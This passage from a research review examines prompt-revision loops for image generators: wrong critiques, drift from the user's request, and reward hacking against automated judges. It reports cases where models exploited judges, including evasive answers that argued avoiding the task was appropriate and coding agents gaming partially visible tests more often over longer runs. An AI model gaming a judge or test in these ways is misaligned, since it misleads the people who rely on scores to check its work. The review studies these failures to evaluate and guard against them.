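Wang and colleagues describe the ImgEdit-Bench results in two ways. Their tables list prompt revision and reinforcement learning in separate rows, and their abstract says the loop changes no parameters. But in the text, they write that revision raised the score of "the RL-tuned Flux model" from 3.84 to 4.01, and that the best Qwen-Image-Edit score came from using both methods.

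If the rows report separate methods, revision alone gained 0.49 points on Flux, compared with 0.32 for reinforcement learning, and the claim that revision can replace fine-tuning holds. If revision was applied to the fine-tuned model, it added only 0.17 points, and the paper has no result for revision alone. In that case, the ability that revision released might have come from the fine-tuning.

The Flux scores fit better if revision and fine-tuning were applied separately. If revision had been added to the fine-tuned model, it would have lowered visual quality on GEdit-Bench from 8.24 to 7.61. The Qwen-Image-Edit scores are harder to interpret. On PICA-Bench, revision scored higher than reinforcement learning in all eight categories, by almost seven points on local changes and by less than two points in the other seven. This could happen if one method built on the other, but two separate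 methods that use the same judge could also have similar scores across categories.

The reported compute for fine-tuning is inconsistent too. The text gives 384 GPU-hours per generator, while the table of training settings gives about 16. If an editor needs ten seconds per image and fails 30% of the time, the loop adds an average of 3.4 seconds per request. At 384 GPU-hours, fine-tuning uses as much compute as the loop adds over about 400,000 requests. At 16 GPU-hours, it uses as much as the loop adds over 17,000 requests, and a busy service would have little reason to choose the loop to save compute. The table labels its figure as wall-clock time, but 16 hours on all 16 GPUs would be 256 GPU-hours, which matches neither number.

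### Which errors a new prompt fixes

Khan and colleagues reported results by type of error, which helps show when revision works. GPT-4o revised each prompt three times with the seed fixed, and the loop returned the last image. The table shows success rates in percent. All rows are from GenEval except negation, which comes from a benchmark where some prompts name things that must not appear in the image.

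| Type of prompt | Flux, original | Flux, revised | DALL-E 3, original | DALL-E 3, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 10.0 | 55.0 | 31.6 | 73.7 |
| Position | 19.0 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 45.0 |
| Counting | 68.8 | 71.3 | 48.8 | 60.0 |
| Two objects | 75.8 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| One object with a colour | 77.7 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 86.2 |
| Two objects with colours | 48.0 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |

Luck can't easily explain this pattern. If the loop had kept good images and retried bad ones, luck would have helped in every row. Four independent tries with a 48% chance of success include at least one success 93% of the time, so the success rate for two objects with colours should have risen sharply, but Flux's didn't improve at all. The gain on positions must therefore come mostly from the wording, unless revision made colours worse by about as much as luck improved them. Biases shared by the judge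 and the grader are also an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4o wrote the revisions and GenEval grades positions with an object detector.

Negation is probably easy to fix because a new prompt can leave out the unwanted object. For a scene "without dogs", it can simply describe an empty park. Positions are similar, since a writer can describe a scene in which an odd arrangement would be normal. Rewriting helps less with "a white car and a red sheep", because the prompt already states both colours and the generator still has to attach each to the right object.

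Even so, revision often failed to correct the positions of objects. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, DALL-E 3 never put a red elephant on top of a blue mouse, however the critic phrased the prompt. The critic was Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model than GPT-4o. With Flux on GenEval, Qwen raised the success rate on positions from 19% to only 29%, while GPT-4o raised it to 49%. A score after revision is therefore a lower bound on what the generator can do, and a better critic may raise the score.

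Khan and colleagues argue that revision helps most when the generator has a strong language component, because such a generator can use a detailed prompt. Their results are mixed. On the benchmark with the negation prompts, the oldest generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gained the most, 15.3 points, compared with 12.9 for Flux, 11.7 for DALL-E 3 and 11.0 for Stable Diffusion 2.1. But the newer models had a larger share of their initial failures removed by revision, 30% for Flux and 28% for DALL-E 3, compared with 25% and 18% for the two older models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also got worse at matching attributes to objects, falling from 42% to 30%. A weak generator can gain a lot from revision, but it seems more likely to get worse at some tasks.

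### Rewriting without seeing the image

Khan and colleagues suspected that Flux's flat result for two coloured objects came from a limitation of the generator itself. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Text-to-Image Generation with Input-Side Inference-Time Scaling*, got a better result from the same generator by rewriting prompts blind. They trained a language model, Llama 3 70B, to do the rewriting. For each training prompt, it wrote several versions, a frozen generator turned each into an image, and a vision-language model compared the images in pairs. The rewriter then learned to prefer the version that won most often over the one that lost most often. After training, it needs only the user's text.

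This rewriter raised the success rate for two coloured objects from 49% to 56% with FLUX.1-dev and from 43% to 57% with the faster FLUX.1-schnell. The generators therefore already had at least some of the ability, but the prompts from Khan and colleagues' critics had not brought it out.

On prompts about position, rewriting without a critique did as well as the critique loop. FLUX.1-dev succeeded on 22% of the original prompts. Asking a language model to rewrite them raised this to 47%, adding example rewrites to the instructions raised it to 54%, and training raised it to 58%. Khan and colleagues' critique loop raised success from 19% to 49%, with up to four images and three critiques per prompt. The set-ups differ, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but a plain rewrite with no critique brought most of the improvement.

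This supports the first claim in the hypothesis and weakens the case for the critique. Flux can handle many of these positions in one pass, and a language model can often find a suitable prompt without knowing what went wrong. Jaiswal and colleagues' explanation, that the generator can't meet all the requirements at once, also doesn't fit requests with only two objects, though their argument was about much longer prompts.

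Blind rewriting doesn't always help, as the VisualPrompter results with Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed. One reason may be that older generators have weaker text encoders and can't use a longer description.

#### How much the image adds

In *PRISM*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of what the image itself contributes. They trained one 8B vision-language model to rewrite prompts, either from the text alone or from the text, a first image and a critique of that image. During training, the model wrote eight versions of each prompt, a frozen generator made an image from each version, and a frozen copy of the model scored the images for accuracy, aesthetics and likely human preference.

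The table compares both ways of using the trained model on 2,000 prompts. PickScore and ImageReward are reward models, and CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the original text. The last column divides the text-only gain by the gain with feedback.

| Generator | Measure | Original prompt | Rewritten from text | Rewritten with feedback | Share from text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.219 | 22.457 | 22.526 | 95% |
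| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | ImageReward | 0.989 | 1.218 | 1.285 | 77% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIPScore | 0.282 | 0.291 | 0.299 | 53% |
| FLUX.2-klein | PickScore | 20.782 | 22.319 | 22.948 | 71% |
| FLUX.2-klein | ImageReward | 1.066 | 1.205 | 1.286 | 63% |
| FLUX.2-klein | CLIPScore | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.300 | 47% |

The trained rewriter got nearly all of the PickScore gain on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the study's main generator, without seeing an image. Feedback mattered more for the match with the text, where it roughly doubled the gain. This would make sense if a rewriter can learn in advance what makes pictures attractive but needs feedback on each image to identify missing objects. Feedback also mattered more with FLUX.2-klein, which Tang and colleagues used to test whether their method works with another generator. The rewriter may have learned the typical faults of Stable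 Diffusion 3.5 and needed the critique to identify those of an unfamiliar model.

The version with feedback called the generator twice, while the text-only version called it once. Giving the text-only rewriter a second image and a judge to choose between the two might have closed part of the gap, but Tang and colleagues did not test this. They also reported scores on the tests of detailed accuracy for only one version of the trained model, so the effect of feedback on specific errors is unclear.

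The judge is a bigger problem here than in GenEval. Tang and colleagues averaged ImageReward, PickScore and a third reward model to create the preference scores that the model learned to predict, then graded the final images with the same three. Both versions of PRISM benefit from this, so it affects the size of the gains over the original prompt more than the comparison between the versions.

Without training, image feedback was much less useful. One round of revision with an outside critic raised the score on TIFA, a test of accuracy, from 76.1 to 86.3, but lowered PickScore from 21.219 to 20.984. PRISM reached 91.4 on TIFA and 22.526 on PickScore with the same number of calls. A critic that only corrects errors can apparently make a picture less attractive while improving its accuracy.

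### Detail that would help any generator

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a rival explanation, that a refined request may just provide extra context that would benefit any model. In its simplest form, this means that longer prompts give better images. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* provides evidence against that. It tests increasingly long prose descriptions on five open generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, using 150 prompts. A vision-language model compared each image with the one from the shortest description. All five generators did worse with the longest description than with the shortest.

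The longer descriptions mostly said the same things at greater length. To separate information from length, the paper uses a measure called grounded perplexity gain:

GPG(y, I) = Σ_t m_t [log p(y_t | I, y_{<t}) − log p(y_t | y_{<t})]

Here y is the description, I is the image, and m_t is 1 for words that carry content and 0 for the rest. Each term measures how much easier it is for a fixed vision-language model to predict the next word when it is given the image. The total hardly rose as the prose got longer, but it rose with structured descriptions that listed each object's position, attributes and relations. Image quality also rose, but this generator was trained to use such descriptions, so an ordinary frozen generator might not benefit.

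This rules out length as an explanation, but not the information a critique adds. For example, a critique might say the awning should be green, and perhaps any generator would benefit from that detail.

#### Running the same prompts on two generators

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested whether better prompts help every generator. In December 2023, they asked people to write at least ten prompts each to reproduce a target picture as closely as possible. The analysis covers 1,893 people, each randomly assigned to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting their prompts. Participants did not know which model they had. Each prompt's score was the average similarity between ten images it produced and the target, which removes most of the effect of chance.

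People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than those using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts from each group on both models. Prompts written for DALL-E 2 scored 0.0084 higher on DALL-E 3, which is 51% of the difference. The rest came from people writing better prompts for DALL-E 3, which were 24% longer on average.

So nearly half of the improvement the new model could offer did not appear with the old prompts. That fits the definition of under-elicited ability well, and participants found this ability the way a critique loop does, by looking at each image and changing the prompt.

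When Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 on DALL-E 2, they found no clear benefit over the prompts written for DALL-E 2. The difference was 0.0020, compared with 0.0079 on DALL-E 3. This is some evidence against the rival explanation that the extra detail helps every model equally, since the two differences should then be the same. But the DALL-E 2 estimate is imprecise (p = 0.56), so the true benefit there could be about as large as on DALL-E 3.

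GPT-4's rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. It often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning, which didn't help people trying to match a specific picture. Blind rewriting can therefore hide or reveal an ability, depending on whether it fits the user's goal.

### Knowledge supplied by the critic

In the blackboard example, the critic solved the problem and the generator only had to draw the solution. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up something close to this on a large scale in *Blending Concepts*. They collected 1,500 visual metaphors, such as a cigarette whose shadow has the shape of a handgun, and wrote two prompts for each. The conceptual prompt names the two things to combine and the intended meaning, while the descriptive prompt spells out the picture. A vision-language model then answered multiple-choice questions about the generated images. The table shows the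 percentage of correct answers.

| Generator | Conceptual prompt | Descriptive prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 3.1 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 84.8 | 89.2 | 4.4 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.0 | 87.3 | 11.3 |
| Z-Image | 72.4 | 85.9 | 13.5 |
| OmniGen2 | 61.4 | 78.0 | 16.6 |

The weaker generators gained most, and FLUX.2-dev nearly caught up with GPT Image 1.5. They could draw most of these pictures, so that ability was under-elicited, but their ability to invent them was missing or weak. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker models lack the reasoning needed to turn an idea into a composition. A critique loop would raise the score whether an ability was under-elicited, weak or missing.

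The gains may be somewhat inflated. The model that wrote the questions used the descriptive prompts as a source, so a generator that produced a different but equally good metaphor could lose points.

A critic can also supply facts. *World-To-Image* (2025) describes a system that looks up unfamiliar things online and gives the generator both a better prompt and reference pictures. It attributes its gains to a "latent capacity to represent new entities", much as Wang and colleagues do. But drawing a new product from a photograph shows that the generator can copy a design, not that it had already learned what the product looks like. *World-To-Image* also acknowledges that the method can't add fundamentally new capabilities, since it leaves the generator unchanged.

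Position prompts are less open to this objection, because a prompt like "A train above a potted plant" contains everything one needs to judge the image. The gains from 19% to 49% and from 22% to 58% are therefore the best evidence that Flux had abilities its users' prompts didn't bring out. The editing results are less clear evidence. A refined request can restate what is in the source image, but it can also tell the editor how a reflection should look, in which case the judge has supplied the physical reasoning.

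### What a score from one prompt shows

A benchmark score usually comes from a single wording of each request, so it measures how well the generator does for someone who writes that way. It is only a lower bound on what the generator can do. With GenEval's original wording, FLUX.1-dev fails nearly four in five of the prompts about position, but it can get more than half of them right when they are reworded.

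Rewriting prompts can also change how generators compare. In the tests by Chen and colleagues with the trained rewriter, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially scored 61% on two coloured objects, against 49% for FLUX.1-dev. After rewriting, both scored 56%, so Stable Diffusion's original lead was partly due to GenEval's wording suiting it better.

*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) concludes from this kind of result that comparing two generators on an identical prompt is "often unfair", because each learned from its own style of captions, and that each should get a prompt adapted to it. This is in some tension with the rewriting experiments, in which a rewriter trained with one generator usually worked about as well with another. Adapted prompts also mean that the score measures the generator and the rewriter together, and if the rewriter may add anything, the blackboard problem returns. Reporting one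 score for the plain request and another for the best prompt that adds no new facts would show how far the generator depends on good wording.

### An experiment that could decide

Wang and colleagues suggest looking for latent ability in the generator's internal activations. That could show whether the activations encode "above" even when the output doesn't reflect it. But the claim that a better prompt exists is about behaviour, so researchers can test it by running prompts on many seeds, as Jahani and colleagues did.

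One test could start with 200 requests on which the first image failed and compare five prompts for each: the original, a revision based on a critique of the failed image, a revision based on a critique of some other image, a blind rewrite by the same model, and a revision that may only reword the request. People would check that the reworded version adds no facts. Each prompt would produce 32 images with new seeds, and every image would count, with no judge choosing the best. People, or at least a model that had no part in the revisions, would grade the images. The test would also run the same prompts through a second, weaker generator.

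| Comparison | Result that would support the latent capability hypothesis | Rival explanation if the result is different |
|---|---|---|
| Revised and original prompt, new seeds | The revised prompt succeeds far more often | The second draw was lucky |
| Revised prompt and blind rewrite | The revised prompt succeeds more often | Better wording helps, but the critique isn't needed |
| Matching and mismatched critique | Only the matching critique helps much | Any rewrite or added detail would do |
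| Rewording only and free revision | Rewording brings most of the gain | The critic supplies the answer |
| Strong and weak generator | The gain is larger where the ability is | The detail would help any model |

Unlike a tie in the other comparisons, a tie with blind rewrites would not count against the claim that the generator already has the ability. It would only show that a critique isn't needed to release it, and the position results already suggest something similar.

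With five prompts per request and two generators, the experiment needs 64,000 images. Generating them would take about 31 GPU-hours at 1.75 seconds per image, the speed of Bhatnagar's set-up. Grading the images would cost more than generating them.

Adding requests with many requirements would also test Jaiswal and colleagues' explanation. If the best single prompt still fails on most seeds while a series of edits with the same model succeeds, the generator can't satisfy those requests in one pass with any prompt the critic found. A better critic might find a prompt that works, so the test should use several of the strongest critics available.

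## Wrong critiques, drift from the request and optimising for the judge

A loop can also turn a good image into a bad one. Suppose the first image is right with probability p, and the judge wrongly finds fault with a share α of right images and correctly finds fault with a share d of wrong ones. If a revised prompt succeeds with probability p′ and there is no accept-or-revert gate, one round of revision changes the success rate by

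(1 − p) · d · p′ − p · α · (1 − p′).

The first term is the gain from repairs, and the second is the loss from good images that the loop replaced with bad ones. With invented rates of α = 0.2, d = 0.8 and p′ = 0.5, revision adds 20 percentage points for a generator that is right 40% of the time and nothing for one that is right 80% of the time. False critiques therefore matter more as generators improve.

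Khan and colleagues' results fit this. Revision helped a lot on GenEval's position prompts, where Flux started at 19%. On their other benchmark, Flux fell from 81.5% to 77.0% on positions after three revisions, and DALL-E 3 fell from 73.0% to 71.0% on matching attributes to objects. That benchmark has only 320 prompts in four categories, so each drop is a few prompts at most. Still, three more images per prompt should have helped if the loop had kept the best one.

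### Flaws that are not there

RationalRewards revises the prompt if any of up to four scores falls below 3.0. If each of four scores has an independent 5% chance of wrongly falling below that threshold for a good image, the loop will needlessly replace about 19% of good images. Wang and colleagues report how often their judge picks the preferred image from a pair, which doesn't measure how often it scores good images too low. Running the judge on images that people have already marked as correct would measure this.

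In one of Khan and colleagues' failure cases, a matte black pineapple turned teal in later rounds, and the same colour appeared in the things around it. They explain that the critic sometimes reports a problem that isn't there, and the resulting errors can persist from round to round.

The design of their loop makes this likely. In each round, the critic receives the latest image along with every earlier prompt and critique, and is told to reuse suitable parts of that history. A false remark from round one is still in the input in round three, and nothing marks it as false. If a critic wrongly notes that the café's green awning was blue in the source photograph, the next prompt asks for a blue awning, the editor paints one, and the new image matches the critic's notes. Only another look at the source would reveal the mistake. Khan and colleagues' loop also returns the last image whatever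 it looks like, so an error in the final round reaches the user.

Some of their other failures, such as the red elephant and the blue mouse, start from a correct critique. In another case, DALL-E 3 could draw a crimson banana and a black apple but couldn't put them on the correct sides, and the last image was a split view. Khan and colleagues suspect that the critic and the generator sometimes differ in vocabulary, so a rewording that makes sense to one has no effect on the other. They hope enough rounds would close the gap. In their own test, people rated images for 200 prompts after one to six rounds and found only marginal gains beyond the third, which gives this hope little support.

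A false critique can still improve a prompt. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examines a prompt that a critic helped to write for logic puzzles about who is telling the truth, and traces one of its instructions to a factually wrong critique. The instruction effectively banned the answer "unknown", which is sometimes correct. It still raised the score, because the model usually gave that answer when it had stopped reasoning too early. A more accurate instruction did worse. Checking critiques for truth would have removed this useful instruction, which is a reason to test the revised output as well.

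An accept-or-revert gate can undo a revision based on a wrong critique, but it relies on the same judge that made the mistake. Asking the judge several times helps if its errors are random, but not if it makes the same error every time. *MAESTRO* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) has the judge compare the new image with the best one so far several times, showing each image first equally often, and uses the majority decision.

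### Drift from the request

Khan and colleagues print the successive prompts for some of their images. One user request is for an oil painting of a couple in formal evening wear caught in a downpour with no umbrellas. The first revision adds a city street with reflections and a vintage car. The third correctly includes an instruction to remove the umbrella, but it also includes one to make the car "slightly more prominent", so the loop was by then refining a detail the user had never mentioned.

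Revisions can also change what the user asked for. The second revision of "A laptop on top of a teddy bear" put the laptop "on top of its lap", and the third kept the change. Revisions to a prompt for a storefront with "Google Research Pizza Cafe" written on it added requests for Google's colours and for the removal of anything that didn't suit the brand.

The critic compares each image with the original request, so it shouldn't mistake its own additions for requirements. But it also has to write an enhanced version of the last prompt, so additions tend to carry over. The comparison won't necessarily remove them, because an addition such as a vintage car doesn't contradict a request for a couple in the rain without umbrellas.

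Wan and colleagues describe a more serious kind of drift. When a user asks for something fantastical, the model that revises the prompt may treat the request as illogical and "fix" it. These changes can compound over several rounds. Before generating an image, MAESTRO therefore checks each new prompt against yes/no questions derived from the user's own words. If the prompt fails one, a language model may rewrite only the part responsible. For "square red apples on a tree with circular green leaves", this check should stop the loop from making the apples round.

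The questions can drift from the request too. One request is for a studio close-up of an antique book with "knowledge is power" painted on the cover. MAESTRO's questions include whether the background is uncluttered, which the user didn't ask for. Its first rewrite puts the book in front of a dark oak bookshelf full of old volumes. Both are plausible readings of a short request, but they conflict with each other.

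#### What memory and gates can do

Memory preserves earlier mistakes as well as corrections. A gate rejects revisions that the judge scores lower, and MAESTRO also revises only the best prompt so far, but neither measure prevents a revision from adding an unrequested detail that raises the judge's score.

MAESTRO's results suggest that these safeguards are still worth having. Wan and colleagues compared it with an older loop that asks a model to improve the prompt after each image and keeps no record of the best one. They used DSG-1k prompts that had produced errors in all eight of their original images. The unchanged prompts scored 0.772 and a single blind rewrite scored 0.815. The older loop scored 0.806, below the blind rewrite, although it could use up to eight images. MAESTRO scored 0.882. It differs from the older loop in several ways, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the gate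 or the intent check alone.

Refining text leads to similar problems. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tracked language models as they refined ideas, code and mathematical answers over several turns. It measured how far each answer drifted from the original intent, and listed stagnation and over-engineering among the common failures. For ideas and code, any improvement came early, but in mathematics later turns could still help if the prompt asked for elaboration.

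Additional rounds don't have to damage what is already right. In the examples in *Refinement via Regeneration* (2026), another round removed a duplicate Saturn behind a whale and left correct images correct. But these are a few selected cases, and the method has one model regenerate the image without revising the prompt, so we can't infer much from them about how often revising a prompt loses something that was already right.

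### Optimising for the judge

A judge's score is a proxy for what people want. Reward hacking means raising that score by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a 2023 study of reward models by Gao and colleagues for the usual pattern, in which the judge's score keeps rising as optimisation continues, while true quality first improves and then declines.

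Wahi includes a small example in which one can calculate this exactly for best-of-n. There are five possible outputs. The best has a true quality of 0.9, a probability of 16% and a judge's score of 0.80. Another has a quality of only 0.4, but the judge gives it 0.92. The judge's favourite has a quality of 0.1 and a score of 1.00, and it turns up once in 200 draws. The other two are common and mediocre or worse, and the judge scores them about right. One can think of the two overrated outputs as glossy pictures that ignore the request. Applying Wahi's formula to several values of n gives:

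| Samples, n | Average score from the judge | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

With up to eight samples, selection mostly picks better outputs. Beyond that, it mostly picks outputs the judge overrates, and with 256 samples the result is worse than a single sample. The decline starts later if the overrated outputs are rarer. There is no decline if the judge overrates everything by the same amount, because the ranking is still correct. If the judge overrates a common bad output, quality can fall from the start.

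Real systems show the same curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that the accuracy of best-of-n on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as n grew. Its remedy uses a principle of pessimism from reinforcement learning to make selection more cautious about high scores, and with it accuracy kept rising. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking once n is large. In a milder case, a vision-language judge accepted wrong images from Bhatnagar's best-of-16 more often than wrong images from the retrained model.

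#### Hard prompts

On a hard prompt, every output may be unacceptable. If the judge wrongly approves 5% of such outputs, the chance that it approves a bad one is 5% with one sample and 81% with 32. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, found that the number of unacceptable outputs that got through more than doubled when the number of samples rose from one to 32.

They blame the training data. People who choose between two answers show which is better, but not whether either is good enough. Rho and Lee therefore let people reject all the answers and define the reward of answer y to request x as

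R(x, y) = log P(choose y) − log P(reject all).

A positive reward means that a person is more likely to accept the answer than to reject everything on offer. The system draws a small batch, stops if an answer clears a threshold, and otherwise draws another batch. It can also return nothing. In a test with film reviews, the system made 70% fewer false acceptances than ordinary best-of-n when tuned for reliability.

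The threshold of 3.0 in RationalRewards has a similar purpose, but it is based on human choices between two images, with no option to reject both. A loop is also no more guaranteed to produce a good image than best-of-n is. If it runs for up to ten rounds and stops at the first image that passes, the judge has up to ten chances to approve a bad one.

#### Sampling by chance, revision by instruction

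Best-of-n can return an output that the judge overrates only if it happens to sample one. If the original prompt produces such an output once in 10,000 draws, best-of-16 will return one at most 16 times in 10,000. A critique can make such outputs common by getting the overrated feature added to the prompt. Suppose a judge gives too much credit for dramatic lighting and its critiques keep recommending it. The next prompt will include dramatic lighting, and a flaw in the judge's scoring that rarely mattered under best-of-n will affect nearly every image.

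Wahi reports a case like this in a system that revises a language model's standing instructions. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that passed the judge's check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. Such a problem in a shared prompt affects every later request, while in a loop that writes a new prompt for each image it affects only that image.

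There is a mathematical difference as well. If the judge's errors lie within a range of width M, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs, the average error can change by at most

M · √(d / 2).

Best-of-n has a known limit on d, but limiting a prompt's length does not limit d, because one short instruction can change the output completely. The best-of-n limit is weak in practice, at 0.31 M for two samples and 0.96 M for sixteen, which is nearly the whole range. Wahi also warns against ranking the methods by divergence alone, since a small change can exploit the judge's mistakes and a large one can avoid them.

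#### What happens over several rounds

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a revision loop on 23 college application essays. In each of five rounds, one copy of GPT-3.5 scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote it. Both had the same written rubric. Three people then scored each version by that rubric, and no one saw more than one version from the same series of revisions.

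The judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation were the only part of the rubric on which both sets of scores kept rising. When GPT-4 filled both roles, the judge's scores were also too high, but the human scores improved in the later rounds.

Much of the inflation seems to come from the shared conversation. When another copy of the judge scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap also lost statistical significance when the judge and the writer saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that shared context leads the judge and the writer to misread the rubric in the same way. A loop can avoid some of this inflation by giving the judge only the request and the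 latest output, as RationalRewards does.

The experiment didn't include best-of-n, so it doesn't show that revision exploits a judge faster than sampling does. The models are also old, and the writer always started from the previous draft. More recently, *SpecBench* (2026) describes thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly improved code and could see only some of the tests. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents were responding to test results, not to a judge's written critique, but the increase is still a reason to keep the number of rounds small.

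### Do written reasons resist reward hacking?

Wang and colleagues argue that a judge is harder to exploit if it has to justify its scores, because a high score then needs visible evidence. They support this with reinforcement-learning runs with rewards from three judges. MultiReward returns only a number. Qwen3-VL-32B can write reasons but isn't specially trained on human preferences. The table shows the generators' overall scores on UniGenBench++, a text-to-image benchmark.

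| Generator | Before training | MultiReward | Qwen3-VL-32B | RationalRewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 60.97 | 60.12 | 66.53 | 70.34 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 60.71 | 62.55 | 66.71 | 70.56 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 75.61 | 80.17 | 82.60 |

With MultiReward, the reward for Qwen-Image kept rising while the pictures visibly got worse. With RationalRewards, the reward and the benchmark scores rose together, which is good evidence that RationalRewards is the better training signal. The exception was lettering with Stable Diffusion 3.5, where RationalRewards lowered the score from 15.23 to 10.05 and MultiReward raised it to 21.84.

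The runs don't show that the reasons are responsible, because RationalRewards and MultiReward differ in their training data and underlying models as well as in whether they write reasons. A fair test would train the same model on the same preferences without the reasons. The proposed mechanism also doesn't fit the published format for judging single images, in which each score comes before its justification.

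A more accurate judge might be harder to exploit, whether or not it gives reasons. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics with judges that only answered whether a solution was correct. In one case, the share of test answers the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91% while true accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones before training tended to be fooled less by the end. Many of the accepted answers were fluent solutions with a mistake, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

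Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, came closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. Smaller judges learned to predict its scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning, and then supplied the reward for training other models. The gold standard's scores for the trained models eventually fell, as usual, when the judges gave only a score, but rose very high when the judges reasoned first.

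The trained models got their high scores by learning to write answers that avoided the task and argued that doing so was appropriate, which the gold standard accepted. Written reasoning had protected the smaller judge from mistakes that the larger one could detect, but not from mistakes they shared. The two kinds of judge had also agreed with the gold standard at fairly similar rates in tests after training. A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples, which Wang and colleagues' preference benchmarks measure, is therefore a poor guide to how well it holds up under optimisation.

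Image rewards also share weaknesses. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested rewards for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt, and all gave high scores to images with unrealistic artefacts. Adding a reward that penalises artefacts reduced the problem.

All of this concerns training, which optimises against the judge far more strongly than one revised prompt does. The single revision in RationalRewards is unlikely to cause severe reward hacking. But the training runs can't show that the loop is safe, because the loop uses the judge's reasons differently, to rewrite the next prompt to suit the judge. To test the claim for the loop, one would run it for many rounds and have people score every image, as Pan and colleagues did with essays.

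### Grading with a similar judge

If the grader shares the judge's mistakes, reward hacking looks like progress. Grading with a different model helps, and TARA's smaller lead with other judges shows how much this can matter. Wan and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 inside MAESTRO and Gemini 2.0 Flash to grade the results. Both models come from one family and may well share some preferences, so the researchers repeated the grading with other models and had three people compare MAESTRO's images with those of the older loop. The people largely agreed with the automatic grader.

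A grader from another company can make the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 also overrated the evasive answers in Liu and colleagues' study, though it had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative writing. Panels of judges have the same weakness if all the judges favour long answers or familiar phrases.

An experiment needs both new requests and an independent grader. As Wahi points out, new requests can reveal that a system has memorised its examples, but a biased judge will be biased on those requests too. For images, GenEval's object detector is useful because it makes different mistakes from a vision-language model, though Bhatnagar's results show that it has its own biases. People are still the best check on whether the user got what they asked for.

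### What a person can check

Anyone can check a critique such as "The awning was green in the source and is now grey" in a few seconds, whereas a score of 2.2 makes no specific claim to verify. The revised prompt is readable too, so someone who compares it with the request can find the vintage car without looking at an image, and can undo the change. Best-of-n leaves only images and their scores.

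Wang and colleagues extended their judge to also mark the problem in the picture. The judge describes the faulty region in words, one model draws a box around it, and another traces its outline. This should make invented flaws easier to catch, because a person can see that nothing is wrong in the marked area.

A readable critique may not be the real reason for the score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compared judges' reasons with people's and found that even the strongest models agreed with the human reasons less than 40% of the time. Someone who reads only plausible critiques may trust a judge more than they should.

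Reading a revised prompt also doesn't reveal everything it will do. Wahi describes PROCTOR, a system in which a language model reviews proposed changes to a prompt. Automatic checks can still reject a change the reviewer approved, and tests after the change can uncover damage the reviewer missed. Someone overseeing an image loop would likewise have to look at some of the images, including ones the judge passed without a critique.
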